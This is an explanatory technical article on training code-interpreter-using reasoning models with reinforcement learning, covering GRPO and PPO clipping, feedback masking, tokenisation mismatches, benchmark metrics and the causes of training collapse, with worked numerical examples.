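# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models that call a code interpreter: exploration, training stability and measured benefit

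## Code-calling models and how reinforcement learning trains them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Some of these models can also write a short program partway through, nearly always in Python, have a code interpreter run it, and use the output as they continue reasoning. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning. Much of the work on it concerns competition mathematics, where a model limited to text has to do arithmetic by predicting digits and check cases by writing them out, and one mistake can invalidate a long solution. An interpreter does the arithmetic and case-checking exactly, provided the program specifies the right computation.

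Simply giving a model an interpreter can lower its performance. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered a Python tool to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family without training them further. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the score of the 4-billion-parameter thinking model fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, and that of the 30-billion-parameter thinking model fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The smaller model averaged only 0.07 tool calls per attempt and the larger one 0.00, so faulty programs can hardly explain the loss. The changed prompt alone seems to have disturbed the models' reasoning.

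Reinforcement learning is now a common remedy. The model attempts many problems with the interpreter available, a program checks each final answer against the known one, and training updates the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. In principle, the model can learn when a program is worth writing without anyone showing it.

### The loop

One complete attempt at a problem is a rollout. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, write it as a sequence of reasoning text $r$, code $c$ and interpreter output $o$, which grows by one triple at each step $k$:

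$$(r_k, c_k) = M(Q \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $M$ is the model, $Q$ the question, $I$ the interpreter, $s_k$ the rollout so far, and $\oplus$ means appending one text to another. The software around the model handles each call, and nothing inside the model changes between calls. When the software detects the end of a code block, it pauses generation, sends the code to a sandbox (an isolated environment where a crash can do no damage), pastes the printed output into the text and resumes generation. If the program fails, the model gets the error message instead. Li and colleagues paste in only the last line of that message, since the rest is mostly file paths. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A tool-call budget caps the number of calls. In Li and colleagues' system, the software ignores any code past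 the cap, so the model has to finish in text.

Take the question of how many positive integers below 1000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. The model might begin with a sentence saying that it will list the multiples of each, followed by this program:

```python
threes = set(range(3, 1000, 3))
fives = set(range(5, 1000, 5))
print(len(threes), len(fives), len(threes & fives))
```

The interpreter returns one line, `333 199 66`. Generation resumes, and the model writes that the 66 multiples of 15 sit in both lists and have to come out of each, so the count is $333 + 199 - 2 \times 66 = 400$. It could stop there. Suppose it checks itself with a second program, where the symbol `^` picks out the numbers that belong to exactly one of the two sets:

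```python
print(len(threes ^ fives))
```

The interpreter returns `400`, and the model gives 400 as its final answer. This rollout has two tool calls and three turns, where a turn is a stretch of model output between two pieces of feedback.

The model wrote all of the text except the lines `333 199 66` and `400`, which the interpreter printed. The model copied the "333" in its sum from the interpreter's output and could have copied it wrongly. The interpreter also doesn't detect valid code that computes the wrong quantity. If the model had written `threes | fives`, which keeps the multiples of 15, the interpreter would have returned 466 without an error. Cheng and colleagues show a real case of this. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model worked through a counting problem in text and arrived at $2420/32 = 75.625$, which cannot be a count. It then made a single late call, with the same faulty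 assumptions written into the code. Integer division dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. After training, the same model computed intermediate results as it went and reached the correct answer, 88.

### Whether variables survive between calls

The second program above uses `threes` and `fives` without defining them. That works in a stateful sandbox, which keeps variables, imports and functions from one call to the next, as a Jupyter notebook does. A stateless sandbox starts every call from an empty environment, so the same program would fail with `NameError: name 'threes' is not defined`, and the model would have to write the definitions again.

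Both stateful and stateless sandboxes are in use. Cheng and colleagues train with a stateful sandbox. *I-PTC* (2026) describes one that executes code statement by statement, so that if a block fails halfway, the variables set before the failure remain. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) runs each call in a fresh process with 30 seconds and one gigabyte of memory. Stateless calls are simpler to spread over many machines because any free worker can take the next one. But *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) reports that language models often write code as if the sandbox were persistent, though they learned during training to work without persistence.

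The benefit of keeping interpreter state between calls depends on the task. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an agent analysed a dataset of deceptive reviews over 10 runs and 150 iterations, and keeping state cut code errors 13-fold, to 91. Data analysis is close to the best case for persistence, since nearly every step uses tables prepared in an earlier one. In a counting problem, persistence saves only two lines of retyping. Models also write code differently in the same sandbox. Cheng and colleagues gave two strong open models the same stateful sandbox. GPT-OSS-120B wrote snippets averaging 137 tokens that reused earlier variables, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote self-contained programs averaging 325 tokens and repeated its definitions.

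### From prompted code to reinforcement learning

The earliest systems used instructions and a few worked examples to prompt a general-purpose model to answer with a program. In 2023 and 2024, projects such as ToRA, MathCoder and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct-TIR interleaved reasoning with code. Most work of this kind used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions. Li and colleagues object that the examples usually came from a stronger model, so the model being trained copied the stronger model's habits of tool use and had little chance to find better ones. The Qwen team added reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, but published few details of how the code interpreter was integrated into it.

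Li and colleagues' system, ToRL, appeared in March 2025. They applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have only been pre-trained on text, without first fine-tuning them on example solutions. This approach is called "zero RL". Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 14 points higher than a model trained the same way without an interpreter. ReTool, also from 2025, kept the fine-tuning stage. According to *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), ReTool's model first learns from 2,000 annotated solutions, a stage called a "cold start", and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

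OpenAI (2025) also trained commercial models this way. It released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach them how and when to use tools. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025. OpenAI warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. The announcement doesn't describe the algorithm, reward or call budget, so the detailed evidence on training comes almost entirely from open research. Open research has since reached a similar score on this exam, with the 30-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues scoring 99.2% in May 2026.

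Developers who publish their methods now generally train specialist models and then combine them, instead of training one model on mixed domains in a single run. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate model for each domain, trained each with the GRPO algorithm described below, and merged more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model generates its own rollouts and learns to match the relevant specialist's next-token probabilities on them. The combined model keeps its earlier reasoning in context throughout a conversation with tool calls, whereas its predecessor discarded that reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. One cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also trains separate experts, including one for tool use, but merges them by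 combining their weights, partly to avoid spending time stabilising a single run over mixed domains. DeepSeek says that merging weights often degrades performance.

Tool use has also become less sequential. OpenAI says GPT-6 supports asynchronous calls, so the model can keep reasoning or call other tools while a call runs. Nearly all the training studies still use the loop above, in which the model pauses at every call.

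### The policy gradient and its restraints

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, $\pi_\theta$. Given a question $x$ and the text so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token $y_t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training looks for weights that raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

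where $\tau$ is a rollout, $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $R(\tau)$ its reward. Most of the work here uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate through an answer-checker or a Python interpreter. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round it. The identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ turns the gradient into an average over sampled rollouts:

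$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The policy gradient is the average over rollouts of the reward multiplied by the change in the model's weights $\theta$ that would make the rollout more likely. A rollout's probability depends on both what the model writes and what the interpreter prints. But the interpreter's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so its derivative is zero and the gradient sums only over tokens the model wrote. This is the mathematical reason for feedback masking, which leaves the interpreter's tokens out of the training loss.

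Raw rewards are a noisy training signal. If a model already solves an easy problem nine times in ten, one more success provides little information. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, and call the difference the advantage, $A$. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1 and the gradient of that constant is zero.

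Generating rollouts is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that produced the data. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token that had probability 0.10 when the old model sampled it and has 0.12 now gets a ratio of 1.2. The further the two models drift apart, the more extreme some ratios become and the less reliable the estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, limits the damage by clipping:

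$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t[\min(r_t A_t,\ \bar r_t A_t)]$$

Here $\bar r_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)$, which equals the ratio itself between the two limits and the nearer limit outside them. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gradient for a token with positive advantage becomes zero once the ratio rises above 1.2, and for a token with negative advantage once it falls below 0.8. Clipping still allows corrections. For example, if a token with negative advantage has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the full gradient lowers the token's probability.

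The upper limit restricts rare tokens the most. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Many recent systems therefore use "clip-higher", which raises only the upper limit, for example to 1.28.

Another restraint is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one from which training started:

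$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the model being trained and the starting model is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The training objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. This penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, whereas clipping compares it with its own version from a few updates earlier. A model may need to move far from its starting point to learn a new behavior such as calling an interpreter. Li and colleagues leave the penalty out.

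Policy entropy is the usual gauge of how much variety remains in the model's behaviour. At a given position it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If one of the two has probability 0.99, it falls to about 0.06, and repeated sampling will produce nearly the same text each time.

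### A group of eight rollouts

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network of roughly the same size as the model, which estimates how well a partial solution is likely to turn out. This adds greatly to the cost, and the estimates are poor when the only reward is a single 0 or 1 at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples $G$ rollouts of the same problem and compares them with one another:

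$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} (R_i - \mu)^2}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, and the rest of the objective is the clipped one from PPO with the KL penalty as a separate term:

$$L^{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}\Big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t \le T_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

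where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, so that $\ell_i$ is the average of the clipped term over that rollout.

Suppose the model tries the counting problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 400, twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero, and the rarer outcome has the larger advantage per rollout in absolute value. Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes the scale of the reward, so the +1 and −1 rewards that Li and colleagues use give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

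If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every $R_i - \mu$ is zero, and so is $\sigma$. Implementations either add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, or skip the group. Either way, the reward contributes no gradient. This happens often. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all get the same reward is $0.95^8 + 0.05^8$, or about 66%. The chance is the same for a problem it solves 95% of the time, and about 10% for one it solves 25% of the time.

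Because every token in a rollout gets the same credit, training can reward useless tool calls and penalize good ones. If a rollout finds 400 by hand and then makes a pointless interpreter call, the call also gets +1.73. A good program gets −0.58 if the rollout makes a copying error in its last line. These accidents should partly cancel over many groups, but the formula does not distinguish a useful call from an incidental one.

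*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to control a robot by writing Python. Each training iteration samples 16 tasks and runs each one eight times, for a total of 128 rollouts. The clipping limits are 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The loss covers every token the model generates, both reasoning and code.

### avg@k and pass@k

These models sample their answers, so a score based on one attempt per problem varies between runs, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The measure avg@k reduces this variation by averaging accuracy over $k$ samples per problem. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) report avg@16 on most of their benchmarks in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*.

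pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. The standard way to estimate it is to draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With $n = 16$, $c = 2$ and $k = 8$, it is $3003/12870 \approx 0.23$, so pass@8 is about 0.77. The avg@16 for the same problem is $2/16$, or 12.5%. Substituting that rate into $1 - (1 - 0.125)^8$ gives 0.66, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average. A benchmark's pass@$k$ is the average of the estimates for all its problems.

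The gap between 12.5% and 77% shows how much the two measures can differ for the same model. avg@k estimates how often a user's single attempt will succeed. pass@k is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all, and researchers use it to test whether training has enabled a model to solve new problems or only made it more consistent. It also counts lucky guesses as successes, and these become more likely as $k$ grows.

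### Collapse and premature habit

A common problem in reinforcement learning with an interpreter is collapse, in which the reward climbs for a while, then drops and stays down, often with very large gradients or malformed output. Bai and colleagues attribute the instability partly to unclear boundaries between text and code, and partly to the interpreter's output, which differs from the model's own writing and takes up more of the context as calls become more frequent. A strong starting checkpoint does not rule out collapse. Cheng and colleagues began reinforcement learning from three checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the data. The runs from the first and last checkpoints collapsed, even though the last had a higher pass@1 than the middle one.

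The model can also settle too early on one way of using the tool, because GRPO reinforces whatever the successful rollouts did. If most early successes come from reasoning in text and calling the interpreter once at the end, that pattern becomes more likely and entropy falls. Later groups then contain fewer rollouts that use code to explore, and once the model stops sampling such rollouts, it cannot be rewarded for them. The rollouts in a group also grow more alike, so equal rewards, and therefore empty updates, become more common. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed tool-call budget makes this worse, because the model converges on the few behaviours that earn rewards within it.

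Encouraging exploration can make training less stable, and stabilising training can limit exploration. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying unpredictable, is a standard way to sustain exploration, but Bai and colleagues set it to zero because the added randomness amplified the noise from the interpreter and could cause training to collapse. They also removed the KL penalty, a standard stabiliser, because it kept the model from trying new behaviour.

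## Telling the model's text from the interpreter's output

A rollout contains both tokens the model generated and tokens the software inserted. The training system has to tell them apart during the rollout, to run code at the right moment, and again afterwards, to decide which tokens the loss should cover. Bai and colleagues use the term "interaction boundary" for the rule that determines when the interpreter starts and where its output goes.

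### When the code runs

The software commonly waits for a stop token before running the model's code. The model is supposed to follow each code block with an output marker (three backticks and the word "output"). When the marker appears, the software runs the code just before it and inserts the result after it. This fails when the model omits the marker, as it sometimes does. Bai and colleagues instead run the code as soon as the text contains a complete block, with an opening fence labelled as Python and a matching closing fence.

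Suppose a model working on the counting problem from the previous section writes this, with the fences described in words:

```text
I will count the multiples of 3, of 5 and of 15.
(Python code block opens)
print(len(range(3, 1000, 3)), len(range(5, 1000, 5)), len(range(15, 1000, 15)))
(code block closes)
```

The program is correct and would print `333 199 66`. What happens next depends on the rule:

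| What the model would write next | Stop-token rule | Matched-block rule |
|---|---|---|
| The output marker | The code runs | The code has already run |
| An end-of-text token | No call; the rollout ends without an answer | The code has already run, and the model continues from its output |
| "This gives 333, 200 and 66, so the answer is 401." | No call; the model relies on an invented output | The code has already run, and the model has the real numbers |

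When the stop-token rule misses a call to the interpreter, a rollout with a good program gets the reward for a wrong answer, and training makes the whole rollout less likely, including the program. Bai and colleagues want to remove this noise. Matching also makes mistakes, because it doesn't run a block that the model never closes and it runs blocks that the model wrote only as illustrations.

*Search-R1* (2025) trains models to query a search engine. If the model stops without giving a query or an answer, the software appends a message that its action was incorrect and that it should rethink, and the model resumes generating.

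### The mask

Feedback masking gives every token in a rollout a number $m_{i,t}$, which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the interpreter did. The per-rollout term of the GRPO objective becomes

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The mask removes the interpreter's tokens from the loss but leaves them in the context, so the model can still use `333 199 66` when it writes its next line. The loss is also divided by the number of model tokens instead of all tokens. If a rollout has 600 model tokens and 400 interpreter tokens, dividing by all 1,000 would weaken the gradient on each model token by 40%, and rollouts with long printouts would have less weight. *Search-R1* uses this form of the loss for both PPO and GRPO and also applies the mask to the KL penalty.

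Without the mask, the trainer treats the interpreter's output as text the model wrote. After a successful rollout, the update makes the model more likely to write `333 199 66` itself. If the model later makes a copying error and the rollout fails, the update makes the same correct output less likely. Neither change belongs in the policy gradient, which sums only over tokens the model wrote. The importance ratio is also meaningless for the interpreter's tokens, since the old model never sampled them.

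Interpreter tokens left unmasked can also affect training out of proportion to their number. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability $p$) is $1-p$. This derivative is 0.05 for a token the model chose with probability 0.95, but 0.99, about 20 times as large, for a fragment of an error message to which the model gave probability 0.01.

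*Agent models* (2025) deliberately trains a model to invent tool outputs. Its system, AutoCoA, fine-tunes the model on solutions that use a search engine, first with the search results masked and then unmasked, so that it learns to predict what a search would return. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own search results, which saves the cost of real queries, and it gets real results later. A plausible passage may be good enough for practicing search, but an invented interpreter output defeats the purpose of the call, which was to get a number that the model can't reliably work out in text. Inventing outputs is especially harmful under a stop-token rule, because nothing pauses the model at the end of its code.

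### When the trainer has different tokens

The mask has a one or a zero for each token, so the trainer needs the exact tokens that the model sampled and read. According to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the software that runs an agent typically exchanges text with the model's server, while training operates on token IDs. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, which has a token for "The" but also tokens for "T" and "he". If the model samples the two pieces and the trainer receives only the text, the trainer encodes it as the single token and computes the loss on a token the model never sampled. The update then concerns, in the words of *Miles v0.1* (2026), "a trajectory that never occurred". vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* names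 this problem and describes a server option that returns the exact token IDs.

A single token can contain both the model's text and the interpreter's output if the two are encoded together. Neither 1 nor 0 is the right mask for such a token. Dong and Qin checked 8,564 places in a set of solutions to grade-school problems where a calculator's result follows the solver's text. At 19 of them, encoding the two parts together merged the solver's equals sign with the decimal point or minus sign that began the result. Encoding the parts separately avoids the problem.

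Chat templates can do more damage because they change the text itself. A chat template turns a list of messages into one string, with markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. LMSYS (2026) warns that templates trim whitespace, handle escape characters and repackage reasoning, so the same message can produce different tokens depending on what surrounds it. It also describes a template that silently erases earlier reasoning when new messages are added. If the trainer rebuilds a rollout with such a template, it scores the model's later tokens in a context that lacks the reasoning behind them. In Dong and Qin's constructed test cases, reapplying the template preserved the text in only 2 of 6, and regenerating a tool call from its parsed form preserved it in 0 of 9.

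The usual remedy is to keep the original token IDs. *ProRL Agent* (2026) keeps the IDs from the model's earlier turns, tokenises only the new tool message and appends it. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends the same rule, along with a check that the template leaves everything before a new tool message unchanged, as most templates do. Some other systems pass the conversation as text and then swap the original tokens back in from a buffer. *Agent Lightning v1.0* points out that this swap changes the prompt for the model's next response if the buffered tokens differ from those in the actual request.

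It is less clear how much re-tokenisation matters. In Dong and Qin's experiments, splitting about one token in 25 without changing the text moved a training update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch of data. Real pipelines change far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four models, up to 5.2% of rollouts changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. They also trained 18 pairs of models, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher at the end in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all pairs was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Keeping the IDs is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the template is probably the better place to start looking for the cause of a failed run.

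### The ablations in ETIR

Bai and colleagues tested precise boundaries and masking as parts of their ETIR method, posted in May 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 38,000 problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They used REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, has no critic, but which normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. The tool-call budget rose from two to four during training. Bai and colleagues reported the entropy bonus as off in the 2025 version of the paper and on in the conference version, but listed the same benchmark scores for this model in both.

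They then removed one component at a time:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.4 | 42.3 | 31.6 |
| Without precise boundaries | 84.1 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
| Without masking | 84.0 | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Removing precise boundaries lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.3 points, and removing masking lowered them by 1.6 to 2.6. Scores fell in all six comparisons, which is some evidence that both components help, but the drops are small. On MATH500, where the model answers each of 500 problems once, 2.4 points is 12 problems. On AIME 2024, 2.6 points is about 12 correct answers out of 480.

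The table gives one score per configuration, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if Bai and colleagues repeated the training. When Dong and Qin trained 16 pairs of models that differed only in the order of their training batches, the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Their runs used easier problems and a fixed set of rollouts, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to ETIR, but it is nearly four times the largest loss in the table.

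### Does masking prevent collapse?

The ETIR model trained without masking ended up slightly worse, but still scored 84.0 on MATH500. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that training fails without a mask. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) make that claim for a code interpreter in *CoRT*, a separate project from ToRL. They report that masking made collapse much less likely and prevented training failures, but they don't say how many runs failed.

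*Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use both search and Python. Without the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. *Search-R1* used search alone, with a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO. Without masking, average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 34.3% instead of 43.1%, with lower accuracy on all seven. That drop is much larger than ETIR's, though the model still learned something.

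The most likely explanation for the spread is the amount of tool text in each rollout. A Python call in a mathematics problem often prints one short line, while *Search-R1* inserts three passages per query and Tool-Star's search retrieves ten web pages. The number of calls can't fully explain the spread, since Tool-Star allowed at most three per rollout during training, fewer than ETIR's final budget of four. Dong and colleagues suggest that feedback from several tools is less stable than feedback from one. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of output length.

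Output length is a less convincing explanation for CoRT, which also used only Python. But Li, Tang and colleagues trained a much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) from a family that writes very long solutions. They fine-tuned it on tool-use examples before training it with GRPO. At evaluation they allowed up to 15 calls and 32,768 tokens, whereas ETIR's solutions averaged about 1,700 tokens. Any of these differences could make training more fragile, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

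The two reports may not conflict, because CoRT's claim is about the probability of collapse, while ETIR's ablation shows a final score. If removing the mask made, say, 40% of runs collapse, a single unmasked run would still probably survive. Repeating the ETIR ablation with several random seeds and reporting how many runs failed would test this.

For now, the main reasons to use masking are that it gives the correct gradient and adds almost no computation. There is reasonably good evidence that it prevents collapse when tool outputs are long, but little evidence that it does so when the only tool is an interpreter. Masking is also not enough by itself, since *Search-R1*'s GRPO runs eventually collapsed even with the mask on.

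## Why training collapses after interpreter feedback

Even with feedback masking, the model's next turn still depends on the interpreter's output. The best-known explanation for why training still collapses, from the SimpleTIR project, is that unfamiliar tool output makes the model's later turns erratic, and training on those turns produces enormous gradients. More recent work on function calling attributes the collapse to the markers that open and close a tool call.

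### The signs of a collapse

A collapse usually affects more than the reward. In a July 2025 report on training a base model to use Python over several turns, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe exploding gradient norms (the overall size of the gradient), irregular response lengths and an unstable share of responses with code. They also quote the developers of Kevin, a model that writes GPU code, who saw repetitive or nonsensical responses begin around steps 35 to 40 in several runs. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model frequently began to produce large numbers of malformed tool calls after about 40 steps, which crashed the training.

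Some signs of collapse appear earlier than others. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games. In their PPO run on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best. The average reward collapsed around step 90, when the gradient norm also spiked. Wang and colleagues consider recovery unlikely after such a spike. Entropy is harder to interpret because it fell in the SimpleTIR team's failed runs but rose rapidly or moved erratically during the collapse in two of the RAGEN games.

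A plateau is less serious. The reward stops rising, but gradients stay ordinary and the output stays well formed, so the model keeps what it has learned. A model can also lose variety without any spike. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a form of this that policy entropy doesn't detect. They split the variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ over inputs $X$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

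The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much attempts at the same problem vary. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the problem. If a model varies its wording on every attempt but uses the same reasoning for every problem, the conditional entropy stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero. Across the *RAGEN-2* experiments, an estimate of mutual information correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it at −0.11 to −0.14.

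### From tool output to unlikely tokens

The full *SimpleTIR* paper (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, September 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn training of the same model. Training ran smoothly when the model wrote one response with at most one code block, but over several turns the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. Only the multi-turn version feeds the interpreter's output back to the model as part of the next prompt.

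That output can look very different from the text the model learned from. According to Xue and colleagues, continuing from unfamiliar text makes the model less predictable, so it more often samples tokens to which it gave a very low probability. These tokens also join the context, making it even less familiar for the next turn. Xue and colleagues plotted the token probabilities of one rollout. The probabilities were high in the first turn, low-probability stretches appeared in the model's own text in the second and third turns, and the fourth turn was nonsense.

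One rollout is only an illustration, but separate evidence also links tool output to unlikely text. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured the probability a model assigned to its own responses to 50 questions after different numbers of search calls. The probability fell with every additional round for both a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model.

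### How large the gradient can get

The next step is from unlikely tokens to large gradients. For a token $c$ at position $t$ of rollout $i$, Xue and colleagues give the size of the gradient with respect to the logits $z_t$ as

$$\|\nabla_{z_t} J\|_2 = \frac{m_{i,t}}{\sum_j m_{i,j}} \cdot r_{i,t} \cdot g_{i,t} \cdot |\hat{A}_i| \cdot \sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_v P(v)^2}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the feedback mask, $r_{i,t}$ the importance ratio and $\hat{A}_i$ the advantage. The gate $g_{i,t}$ is 0 where clipping removes the gradient and 1 elsewhere. $P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token.

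Li (2025) derives the square-root expression above in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The derivative is $1 - P(c)$ with respect to the sampled token's own logit and $-P(v)$ with respect to the logit of every other token $v$. The expression is the square root of the sum of the squares of these derivatives.

If the sampled token had probability 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread thinly over many others, the factor is $\sqrt{1 - 1.98 + 0.9801} = 0.01$. If the sampled token instead had probability 0.001 and some other token had 0.99, the factor is $\sqrt{1 - 0.002 + 0.9801} \approx 1.41$, about 140 times as large.

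However, Li shows that $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, is the factor's maximum. It's a little under 1 if the model gives a thousand tokens a probability of 0.001 each, which is closer to the unpredictable state that Xue and colleagues describe. So this factor can keep gradients high across a garbled turn of several hundred tokens, but only the importance ratio in the formula can explode.

A token that had a probability of one in a million when the model sampled it, and now has one in ten thousand, gets a ratio of 100, although its probability has risen by less than 0.0001. Clipping should deal with this, but it does so only when the advantage is positive. With the advantages from the earlier group of eight rollouts, two of them correct, and clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the objective works out as follows:

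| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 100 | 173 | 2.08 | 2.08 (clipped) | No gradient |
| +1.73 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.87 (unclipped) | Gradient, with a ratio below 1 |
| −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.46 (clipped) | No gradient |
| −0.58 | 100 | −58 | −0.70 | −58 (unclipped) | Gradient 100 times its usual size |

The last row is the dangerous case because clipping lets this correction through by design but does not limit its size. Liu and Chen (2026) set out the same four cases in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* and point out that PPO also leaves this correction unbounded.

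Training lowers the probability of tokens in failed rollouts, but an update from other rollouts can accidentally raise it because all tokens share the same weights. Xue and colleagues split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 128, which makes four updates per batch, so the ratios can drift from 1 after the first update. Differences between the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute can also distort the ratios.

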